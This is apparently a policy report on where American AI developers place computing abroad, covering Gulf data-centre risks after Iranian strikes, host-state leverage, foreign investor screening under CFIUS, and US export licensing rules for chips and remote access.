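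The physical danger to a data centre depends on the host country's enemies and on what is near the site. Data centres are hard to hide, and an attacker can stop one without destroying its chips. Brookings notes that damage to transformers, generators or cooling can be enough. Reinforced walls, underground halls and air defences help but add cost, and they may not hold against repeated swarms of cheap drones. The host cannot guarantee safety by treaty, because the attacker is not a party to it.

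Finally, the developer should estimate how much leverage the host will have once the site is running. A simple measure is the amount of work it would lose if the host closed the site:

months of computing lost = share of total computing at the site × months needed to replace it

A developer that lost a site that takes 18 months to replace would lose 1.8 months' worth of its total computing if the site held a tenth of it, and nine months' worth if it held half. In the second case, the host would have serious leverage even without access to the weights. The calculation should use the share planned for the finished site, because the host's leverage grows with every building. The measure leaves out money, and a host that is also an investor or a large customer has more leverage.

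Chavez proposes similar criteria for the US government: strategic alignment, the intended use, the quality of the host's institutions and the scale of the project. Close allies with strong courts would get access to advanced chips by default. Where a host's legal system cannot support oversight, the American side would need contracts that give it direct control, monitoring while the systems run, and limits on which frontier capabilities are exposed there. If those measures are not enough, Chavez would refuse access.

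### How work abroad can escape the home state

If Washington concludes that a training run in Texas is dangerous and wants it stopped, officials can go to court, enter the data centre and switch off the machines. If the data centre is in Abu Dhabi, they need the host's consent to enter. They can still order an American company to stop the run, but the company can obey only while its engineers control the software and can log in. If the host locks them out or takes over with its own staff, the company can no longer carry out the order.

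The order has even less force where the operator is foreign, as a comparison of two Saudi agreements from May 2025 shows. Under one, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the state-owned company HUMAIN plan to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" where AWS runs the cloud and HUMAIN builds its own models. Under the other, with Nvidia, HUMAIN will operate the machines itself, starting with 18,000 advanced chips in a planned 500-megawatt cluster. HUMAIN, whose chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, aims to have 6.6 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. When Chavez reviewed the two deals in October 2025, no security agreement had been published for either.

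When there is no American operator to command, the US government's main remaining tool is its control over the supply of chips. It can refuse further export licences, but the chips already installed keep running. Chavez points out that this makes American policy reactive, because officials revoke a licence only after something has gone wrong, and no US agency is responsible for monitoring how American AI technology is used abroad.

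Chavez also describes a slower way to lose control, which he calls drift. A Gulf operator begins with 100,000 licensed chips. It adds a few thousand more to meet demand, then extra power and cooling, then another building on the same campus. Each change seems small and complies with the rules, so none triggers a new review of the whole site. Eventually the operator is running a much larger system than Washington assessed. The home state could prevent this by approving a ceiling for the whole site, in chips and in megawatts, and treating anything above it as a new project.

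The home state may not know what the chips are doing, even if it can account for every one. Once a national AI company trains models on its own machines, outsiders can see little of who uses the models or for what. The host can gradually set its own rules on surveillance, military use and safety testing. If it does, the country that supplied the technology loses control over part of frontier development, even though nothing was stolen.

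### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled on 15 May 2025 as a 5-gigawatt complex covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi and running on nuclear, solar and gas power. Just Security estimates that it could hold 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than twelve times as many as the largest AI cluster then operating. Filling it would take five years, even with the full 500,000 chips a year.

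G42 owns and pays for the campus, and its subsidiary Khazna builds the data centres. G42 would get a fifth of each year's chips, and the rest would go to the American companies that expect to run AI systems and cloud services there. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the computing was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, so G42's share fits that wording only if G42 counts as an approved provider.

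The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. G42's partners in it are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. On 8 December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nineteen months after the project was announced, those 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the planned campus and about a tenth of the capacity that OpenAI already had at the end of 2025. The Gulf has built quickly during a war, but it has not yet relieved America's power shortage.

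The UAE promised strict measures to prevent chip diversion and control access to the chips, and agreed to work with Washington on checking customers' identities. Chavez expected the export licences to ban Chinese technology and staff and to give the United States logs, audits and the right to inspect. In October 2025, however, the two governments were still negotiating the details, and the campus had no binding security agreement.

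Microsoft and G42 signed an agreement in 2024, after the US and Emirati governments had contributed to the negotiations. The text is secret, but some of the terms are known. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to check compliance, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in the Emirati courts. This gives G42 a good reason to keep its word in an ordinary commercial dispute. It would help much less in a political crisis, because damages awarded two years later would not restore engineers' access to a building they had been locked out of.

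Commentators have also suggested "data embassies", which would put data stored at the campus under American jurisdiction. Just Security reported that it knew of no official decision to adopt the idea. A data embassy would give a developer legal grounds to refuse an Emirati order, but the building would still be on Emirati land and run on Emirati power.

The campus does poorly on legal power and partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so requests from the security services and from the landlord could come from the same man. Nothing public shows that he has misused this position, but a tenant would have few independent officials to appeal to if he did. The UAE agreed to cut its AI links with China in exchange for American technology, and the next section examines how far G42 has done so.

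Abu Dhabi's leverage over OpenAI could become large. OpenAI planned to take 20 per cent of the campus, according to *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article. That would be 1 gigawatt, more than half of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though it will be a smaller share of the company's capacity by the time it is built. In September OpenAI had not signed a lease, and the Journal described the deal as apparently stalled. OpenAI's November agreements in Abu Dhabi, which Lee reports also cover public services, give the emirate some influence over the company even if OpenAI never moves into the campus.

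### The Iranian strikes and the redesign

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another drone damaged a third facility, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military. In April the disruption spread to a second group of data centres in Bahrain and took the whole AWS region there offline. In July the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

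AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres kept apart so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. This design works well against accidents, but it failed in Bahrain because Iranian strikes damaged several zones. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved to other regions, some by restoring backups.

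These sites sold ordinary cloud services. A frontier developer hit in the same way could move a service that answers customers' questions, as AWS's customers moved theirs, but might have nowhere to move a training run. If the only copies of the run's latest weights are in the damaged region, months of work are lost. The developer can prevent that by regularly copying the weights to another country, but this adds another place to protect from thieves and doesn't replace damaged chips.

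The Abu Dhabi campus is itself a target. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE and showing a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. The campus and the base each give an enemy of the United States a reason to attack the area.

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would continue with added protection, and the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, and jamming equipment. The most sensitive data, such as military data, might be stored inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan.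 G42 said only that work was progressing and that it kept the details under review.

Spreading the campus across separate sites would reduce the damage from any one strike, though all of them would still be within range of Iranian missiles. It might also ease an earlier worry, reported by Just Security, that a single national project could take over all the chips on one site. But the developer would have to guard more buildings and trust more local staff. A dispersed campus would suit inference, which the security analysis also supports, better than a record-breaking training run. Work for customers divides easily among sites, but thousands of chips training one model exchange data constantly, and they do it best close together.

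### Which work Abu Dhabi and Britain could take

Even Britain, one of America's closest allies, has strong powers over technology companies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can secretly order communications companies to maintain the technical ability to hand over data, subject to a judge's approval. In 2025 the government reportedly used the act to demand access to encrypted data that Apple stores for its customers. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users. No public case has tested whether such an order could cover a developer's weights, so a developer should keep its keys outside Britain as well.

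Britain does better on the other counts. It has shared intelligence with the United States since the 1940s, so its services are unlikely to pass a stolen American model to China. It is in NATO, and its data centres are not under missile attack. Britain has little leverage over American developers for now, mainly because their sites there are small.

Their size is also the weakness. Even in a safe host country, a developer cannot train a model until the data centre is built. British industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world, and in 2025 the government was still considering special zones to speed up permits and power connections. OpenAI announced Stargate UK apparently without having visited one of its key sites (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer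 was supposed to go.

| Workload | Abu Dhabi | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | No, on the terms made public so far | Acceptable for security, but short of cheap power |
| Research inference | Only with models already on sale, and no secret methods in the tests | Yes, with keys held outside the country |
| Serving released models | Yes, with keys held abroad and spare capacity outside the Gulf | Yes |

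Peace with Iran would remove one objection to building in Abu Dhabi, but the host country would still have power over the site. A binding, published security agreement, with American inspectors in place before the chips arrive, would partly address that second objection. Neither change would make it sensible for a developer to put half of its computing there.

The developer would need to reassess a British site if it grew large enough for the leverage sum to matter. In both countries, the developer also has to repeat the sorting whenever the work changes, because chips used to answer customers' questions in the afternoon can be used to test an unreleased model that night.

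## Screening foreign investors and partners

A developer that decides against training in Abu Dhabi may still want investment from its government. A foreign government that buys shares in a company can learn about the company's work and influence it, even if all the chips stay in the United States. How much the government learns depends more on the investment contract than on the size of the stake.

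### What each right gives an investor

Ordinary shareholders in a private company get little beyond a vote and a claim on profits, so large investors negotiate for more. Most ask for information rights, which oblige the company to send them accounts, budgets and forecasts, usually every quarter. These documents contain no weights or code, but a computing budget can show roughly when the next big training run starts and how large it will be, which an intelligence service would like to know. Investors also question engineers before they invest, and a company that badly wants the money may tell them more than it should.

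A board observer gets about as much information as a director. Directors see strategy papers, security reports and plans for unreleased models, and observers attend the same meetings and usually get the same papers. Directors also vote on these matters, and must by law put the company's interests ahead of those of the investor who nominated them. Observers have no vote and normally owe the company only what a confidentiality agreement requires.

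Many investors can also veto a sale of the company or the issue of shares that rank above theirs. These vetoes protect the value of the investment and rarely affect security. A veto over budgets, partners or the location of computing would be a security concern, because a fund could use it to keep the developer's work in the fund's own country.

In a joint venture, one side often contributes know-how. The American chip designer AMD formed ventures with a Chinese partner, Tianjin Haiguang, in 2016 and licensed processor designs to the ventures for $293 million. AMD said it had consulted US officials beforehand and that they had raised no objection. In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put the partner and the ventures on a trade blacklist. That cut off further help from AMD, but the Chinese engineers kept what they had learned. Staff exchanges can also transfer know-how, with less paperwork.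 An engineer whom a partner sends to a developer for six months will learn which experiments failed, even without access to any model weights.

Promised money can influence a developer more than money already paid. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as the delivery and use of its chips reached set milestones. Google and AMD are American, but a foreign fund could ask for similar terms. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A fund may not need a written condition if the developer expects to ask it for money again next year.

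A stake is passive when its owner gets only dividends, a vote and the published accounts. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has passive stakes of more than one per cent in both Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. These are worth tens of billions of dollars, but the Norwegian state learns nothing from them about how Google trains its models. An investor who put a thousandth of that money into a start-up could learn far more from one technical briefing.

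### How CFIUS reviews a deal

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and offices vote, including Defense, Justice and Commerce.

The committee must first establish its jurisdiction. It can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business, in any industry. A 2020 rule in the Federal Register, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons*, extended the committee's reach to some smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A smaller stake qualifies if it comes with any one of three rights. The first two, listed in the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's guide *Final CFIUS Regulations Are Effective Today*, are access to important technical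 information that is not public and a place on the board as a member or observer. The third, as described by the law firm Proskauer, is involvement in substantive decisions other than by voting shares. Financial information about the company's performance does not count as technical information. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the rule on smaller stakes.

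Most filings are voluntary. The parties must file, at least 30 days before closing, in two situations:

- A foreign government owns 49 per cent or more of the investor, and the investor is acquiring 25 per cent or more of the votes in a business of the sensitive kind.
- The deal gives the investor control or one of the three rights, and the American business makes a critical technology that it would need a US licence to export to that investor.

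Parties that fail to make a required filing risk a fine of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Even when filing is voluntary, the committee can open a review years later, so many companies file anyway to get a clearance they can rely on.

A short declaration gets an answer within 30 days, though the answer may be a request for a full notice. A full notice starts a review of 45 days. If doubts remain, the committee investigates for another 45, which it can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances, and the president then has 15 days to decide:

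45 + 45 + 15 + 15 = 120 days

In practice the process can take longer, because the time limit starts only when the committee accepts the notice as complete. Companies that run out of time often withdraw the notice and file it again.

Most of the difficult cases end in a negotiated agreement. The committee can require the company to keep technical papers from the investor, appoint a government-approved security officer, admit outside auditors or exclude the investor's nominee from certain meetings. If no conditions would be enough, the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the committee had made Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain, a Californian AI chip start-up. Prosperity7 had led a financing round for Rain of only $25 million the year before.

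Investors can also give up the rights that caused the concern. The chip company Cerebras delayed its stock market listing in 2024 while CFIUS examined a stake that G42 was buying. The two companies made G42's shares non-voting, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the stake. But G42 had provided 87 per cent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, and a customer that large has influence even without voting rights.

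In February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster review for investors from allied countries who keep their distance from China. The order also favoured conditions that a company can complete by a fixed date over open-ended monitoring. A company can finish removing a Chinese router, for example, but it has to limit what a board observer hears for as long as the observer holds the seat.

A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 also limits, and sometimes bars, giving certain data to investors with ties to China, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, as described in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

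CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American businesses. It has no authority over an American developer renting a building from G42 in Abu Dhabi, which is a matter for export licensing.

### The same 5 per cent, with and without an observer

Suppose a fund owned by a Gulf government buys 5 per cent of a private American developer. It gets ordinary shares, annual accounts and no other rights. It cannot control the company, and it has none of the three rights that make a smaller stake reviewable. CFIUS therefore has no jurisdiction, and the developer can take the money without filing.

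The votes may be worth even less than 5 per cent, as Anthropic's structure illustrates. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by its founders carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9 per cent. Amazon and Google own 28 per cent of the stock between them in shares that do not vote, which leaves at most 72 per cent that do. A fund with 5 per cent of the stock would have roughly:

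5 ÷ 72 × 49.9 = 3.5 per cent of the vote

That vote elects only three of seven directors, and the founders can outvote everyone else. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four.

Now suppose that the fund pays the same price for the same 5 per cent but also gets an observer seat on the board. At a meeting, the chief scientist reports that a new method has halved the cost of training, and explains in two slides how it works. The observer cannot vote but can take that explanation back to the fund. If the fund's government also finances a model developer at home, the information could be worth more to that government than the dividends.

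The seat lets CFIUS review the stake if the developer counts as a sensitive business. The fund's government owner does not by itself make filing mandatory, because a 5 per cent stake is far below the 25 per cent threshold. But filing is mandatory if the developer would need a licence to export its critical technology to the fund. Whether it would need one can change from one model to the next, depending on which models and methods the Commerce Department controls at the time. In June 2026, for example, the department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all countries and later lifted the restrictions, according to Zhou's summary of the company's filing.

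If the deal goes to the committee, the obvious condition is to separate the technical part of board meetings and ask the investor's observer to leave before it starts. A developer can write this into the contract, and the board papers should be divided the same way. The committee could still review the stake, because the observer seat alone is enough to allow a review.

The fund also cannot avoid review by buying the shares first and asking for the seat a year later. A summary of the law on GovInfo, the US government's document site, lists a change in an investor's rights as a transaction that the committee can review. Informal access is harder to police. If the developer's founders describe the new method to the fund's chairman over dinner, the passive investor has received technical information that it had no right to under the contract. The rule on smaller stakes could then apply, but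 the committee would first have to learn of the conversation.

### Foreign holdings in late 2026

Abu Dhabi has stakes in three competing American developers through MGX, an investment company founded by G42 and the state fund Mubadala. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). MGX also joined xAI's $20 billion round in January, before xAI merged with SpaceX. MGX's share of each round is not public.

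The best estimate of MGX's stake in Anthropic comes from the company's stock market debut on 19 November. A spokesperson put MGX's paper profit at about $20 billion (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). The Associated Press reported that the market valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion that day. The profit alone equals about 1.1 per cent of that value, and the full stake must be somewhat larger because it also includes what MGX paid. *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (界面, 2026) describes MGX as one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, leaving out founders and business partners.

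| Holder | Developer | Amount | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Over 1.1 per cent, worth more than $20 billion on 19 November | Ordinary votes on shares bought at the listing; no special rights made public |
| MGX | OpenAI | Not public; co-led a $122 billion round | Not public |
| MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Not public; joined a $20 billion round | Not public |
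| GIC and Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | Not public; both joined a $65 billion round | Not public |
| Qatar's sovereign fund | Anthropic | Not public | Not public |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | About 13 per cent for $64.6 billion, as planned in February 2026 | Not public |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | $3 billion, announced in February 2026 | Not public |
| TSMC Partners (Taiwan) | Anthropic | Part of a $26 billion private sale | Shares without votes |

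GIC, one of Singapore's two state investors, co-led the $65 billion round in May (GIC 2026). Fortune (2026) lists the Qatari fund among Anthropic's backers but gives no amount. The largest foreign investor in the table is SoftBank, a Japanese company, but most of the public argument is about the Gulf. This focus is reasonable because SoftBank does not answer to a state in the way that MGX does.

Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser who controls G42, also chairs MGX, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. If MGX had information rights at all three rival developers, he could compare their computing budgets. Nothing public shows that it has such rights, but this is weak reassurance because OpenAI is privately held and does not have to disclose its investors' contracts.

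A developer cannot always choose its shareholders. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, its administrators auctioned its large stake in Anthropic. Mubadala bought nearly $500 million of it in March 2024. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* reports that the Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani paid $50 million for shares he now values at about $3 billion. CNBC reported at the time of the auction that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, which it could do because it had some say over the sale. It cannot choose who buys the shares that now trade on Nasdaq, although an ordinary buyer there gets no private information.

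### Why developers take Gulf money

Developers mainly say they need the money for computing. When Anthropic closed its May round, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the money would help the company meet demand and "stay at the research frontier". Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due in the twelve months after September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion over a much longer period.

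Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave staff a franker explanation in a memo that Wired published in July 2025. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He admitted that the returns would enrich dictators, but thought it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success. He was willing to accept purely financial investment but opposed building large data centres in the Gulf, because they could give authoritarian governments direct power over AI.

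Critics called this hypocritical, since Amodei had argued in public that democracies should stay ahead in AI. The more serious objection is that a company can't take the money without giving up some power, because an investor who may fund the next round has influence now. Amodei conceded much of this in the same memo. He expected the prospect of future rounds to give investors some soft power, and his answer was to accept only money that came without conditions. Chavez worries that companies will shape their public positions to keep Gulf funds friendly, which could happen even if no investor ever states a condition.

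The objection is weaker for Anthropic now that it is listed. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, more than enough for its commitments due within the year, and it can now raise money from public investors. OpenAI is more exposed because it is still private, and Abu Dhabi is already its shareholder and customer and may become its landlord. A developer in that position can limit the risk by capping the share of any funding round that comes from one state and by holding enough cash to survive if that state pulls out.

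### Microsoft's investment in G42

The same rights can also give an American company a view of a foreign partner. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, its president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board. G42 had used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and had invested in Chinese technology firms. In January 2024, the head of the House committee on China had asked the Commerce Department to investigate those ties.

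The US government wanted G42 to side with the United States over China, and it could insist because G42 needed American chips. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes Microsoft's investment in G42 as tied to the removal of Huawei, changes in governance, deeper audits and the use of Microsoft's cloud software. The chip licence for the site that Microsoft runs in the Emirates also restricted entry by staff from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations. In mid-September 2024, five months after the investment, Microsoft was still waiting for licences to ship some of the components, according to Transformer, an AI news site.

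G42 said in February 2024 that it had sold its investments in China. Later press reports said that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, had taken over management of G42's technology fund, which had held Chinese shares. If so, G42 would have kept its promise as a company, but Sheikh Tahnoun, one of the people behind it, may still have had influence over the shares.

There is less evidence about equipment. Transformer reported in late 2024 that G42 said it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers and would not deal with companies on the US export control list. Neither the US nor the UAE government has published an inspection report or an inventory of what G42 removed, though officials may have seen both in private. The Commerce Department has since licensed advanced chips for Microsoft's sites in the UAE, which suggests it was satisfied. Such licenses were stronger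 evidence under the Biden administration, which was reluctant to approve these exports, than in 2025, when the White House wanted the Gulf agreements to succeed.

A better test would be to trace each divested share to its final owner and check the serial numbers of the network equipment on site. Even a perfect result would address only the concerns about China and would not reduce the UAE's own power over G42.

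### American money in Chinese AI

American investors have also funded Chinese AI companies. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found in 2023 that they had taken part in 401 investments in these companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17 per cent of the total. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, though this includes money from non-American co-investors.

When investors back Chinese AI companies, the US Treasury worries mainly about the help they give along with the money, because China already has plenty of capital. A good venture investor helps a start-up recruit engineers, find customers and avoid mistakes that other companies in the portfolio have made. If the same firm also backs an American developer, one of its partners may know from the developer's board meetings which research directions are working. The partner could pass this on to a Chinese company just by advising it on what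 to try next, and might not think of it as a secret.

Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems. The ban covers systems intended for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, whatever their size. It also covers any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is about what 10,000 H100 chips can do in a month at realistic efficiency. Investors in companies developing other systems trained with more than 10²³ operations must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

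Some important work fell below the higher threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the usual estimate. On the computing threshold alone, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek as long as it reported the purchase. The rule also exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, provided the buyer gets no more than the usual protections for small shareholders. CFIUS draws a similar line for foreign investment in the United States, also because passive owners have little know-how to give or receive.

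In December 2025 Congress wrote limits on outbound investment into law and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations. Companies that train no large models of their own pose a problem for the drafters. In 2025 the Treasury questioned the American venture firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that Meta later agreed to buy. Manus built its AI agents on other companies' models, so a test based on training computation hardly applied to it. Yet an American investor could teach such a company as much as any other.

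## Export licences for chips and for renting them out

An American developer that builds in Abu Dhabi needs a licence from the US government to send advanced chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses, decides whether to grant the licence. BIS can withhold it until the site's owner agrees to the bureau's terms.

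BIS claims authority over these chips wherever they are. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, but US law also covers foreign-made chips if they depend on American technology. The authority continues after delivery, so an owner who wants to send the chips to another country, or hand them to a different user in the same country, may need a new licence.

### What a licence can require

A licence can control who owns the chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed one to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company will use them elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this includes such companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese developer therefore cannot lawfully avoid the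 licence by having a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips.

An export licence can also control who uses the chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for selling certain chips to China. The buyer must check its customers' identities so that banned organisations cannot log in remotely. The seller may ship at most half as much of the product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States.

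Security conditions are easiest to impose before the chips are exported. In October 2024 BIS began a scheme that gave trusted foreign data centres one standing approval instead of a licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give details of their customers and security measures, and that the host government had to promise that the technology would be safe. That promise helps against smugglers and foreign spies, but not against the host government.

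### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to apply these ideas to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could get chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, among them China, Russia and Iran, which could get almost none. The middle tier was everyone else, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore, Israel and Poland.

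The rule let large companies from the top tier apply for a special status. The BIS notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) explains that a company with this status needed only one authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. In return, it had to limit how much of its computing power it kept in the middle tier, and an American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. The table applies those limits to an American company with one million identical chips.

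| Where the chips are | Limit | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50 per cent | At least 500,000 |
| All middle-tier countries together | At most 25 per cent | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-tier country | At most 7 per cent | At most 70,000 |

The company could have put all 500,000 of its foreign chips in Britain, or put 250,000 there and the rest in the middle tier, spread over at least four countries. To put 70,001 in the UAE, it would first have had to buy more chips for use elsewhere.

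These caps would have limited a host's leverage as well as the flow of chips. If a company loses a site that holds 7 per cent of its computing and takes 18 months to replace, it loses about 1.3 months of work. However, the caps applied to the company that owned the chips, so a developer that rented from several cloud companies could have had far more than 7 per cent of its work in one country without any of those companies breaking the rule.

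Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), and the security standards for approved data centres were to apply from January 2026. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and neither requirement took effect. On 15 May, the original compliance date, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus.

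The campus could hardly have gone ahead under the caps, which let companies place at most 7% of their chips in any one middle-tier country. American companies were to get about 400,000 of the UAE's 500,000 chips a year. To place that many there, they would have needed about 5.7 million chips between them (400,000 ÷ 0.07), and another 5.7 million for the next year's delivery.

BIS then left the rule in place for 18 months without enforcing it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in this period about which parts still applied, since some restated older policy. BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, including its control on exporting model weights.

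### The rule on renting chips

Until that month, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the customer received no hardware or code. This made sense for ordinary cloud services, but it also let a Chinese developer train a model in Malaysia on chips that could not legally be shipped to China.

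BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own rule. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order now requires agencies to use for AI.)

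The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to some overseas data centres. An exporter needs one if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. In export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. BIS decides applications case by case.

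A significant amount means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 chips

The data centre exceeds the threshold with 759 H100s, or with 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have about 36,000 TPP each. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let most buyers outside the embargoed countries import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold.

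A cluster of 758 chips would be very small by the standards of frontier training and would draw less than a megawatt. But if 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations a month, 758 chips working at the same rate per chip could train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months.

An operator cannot stay below the threshold just by dividing the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that data centres count together if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. For example, 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Malaysia would each be well below the threshold, but if linked they would count as 12.7 million TPP. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, although the sites might count as linked if the company joined them for one training run.

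The rule also covers later changes of use. For example, a Thai operator might lawfully import 5,000 H100s for local banks and, a year later, rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The operator would then need a licence, even though the chips have not moved, because the new use takes the site over the threshold. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the start of the rule, to get a licence. If they miss the deadline, they "face future export restrictions", which would stop them from getting new chips but leave the old ones running.

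Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, are exempt. BIS considers them less dangerous than other AI. But they run on much the same hardware, so an inspector would have to examine the software or the logs to tell whether a rack of chips is ranking videos or training a language model.

The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American-owned companies are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed, according to The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026). Licences are also required again for the country groups that needed them before the AI Diffusion Rule, including the Gulf states.

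The table shows what this means for a company with no Chinese parent and no Chinese customers above the threshold.

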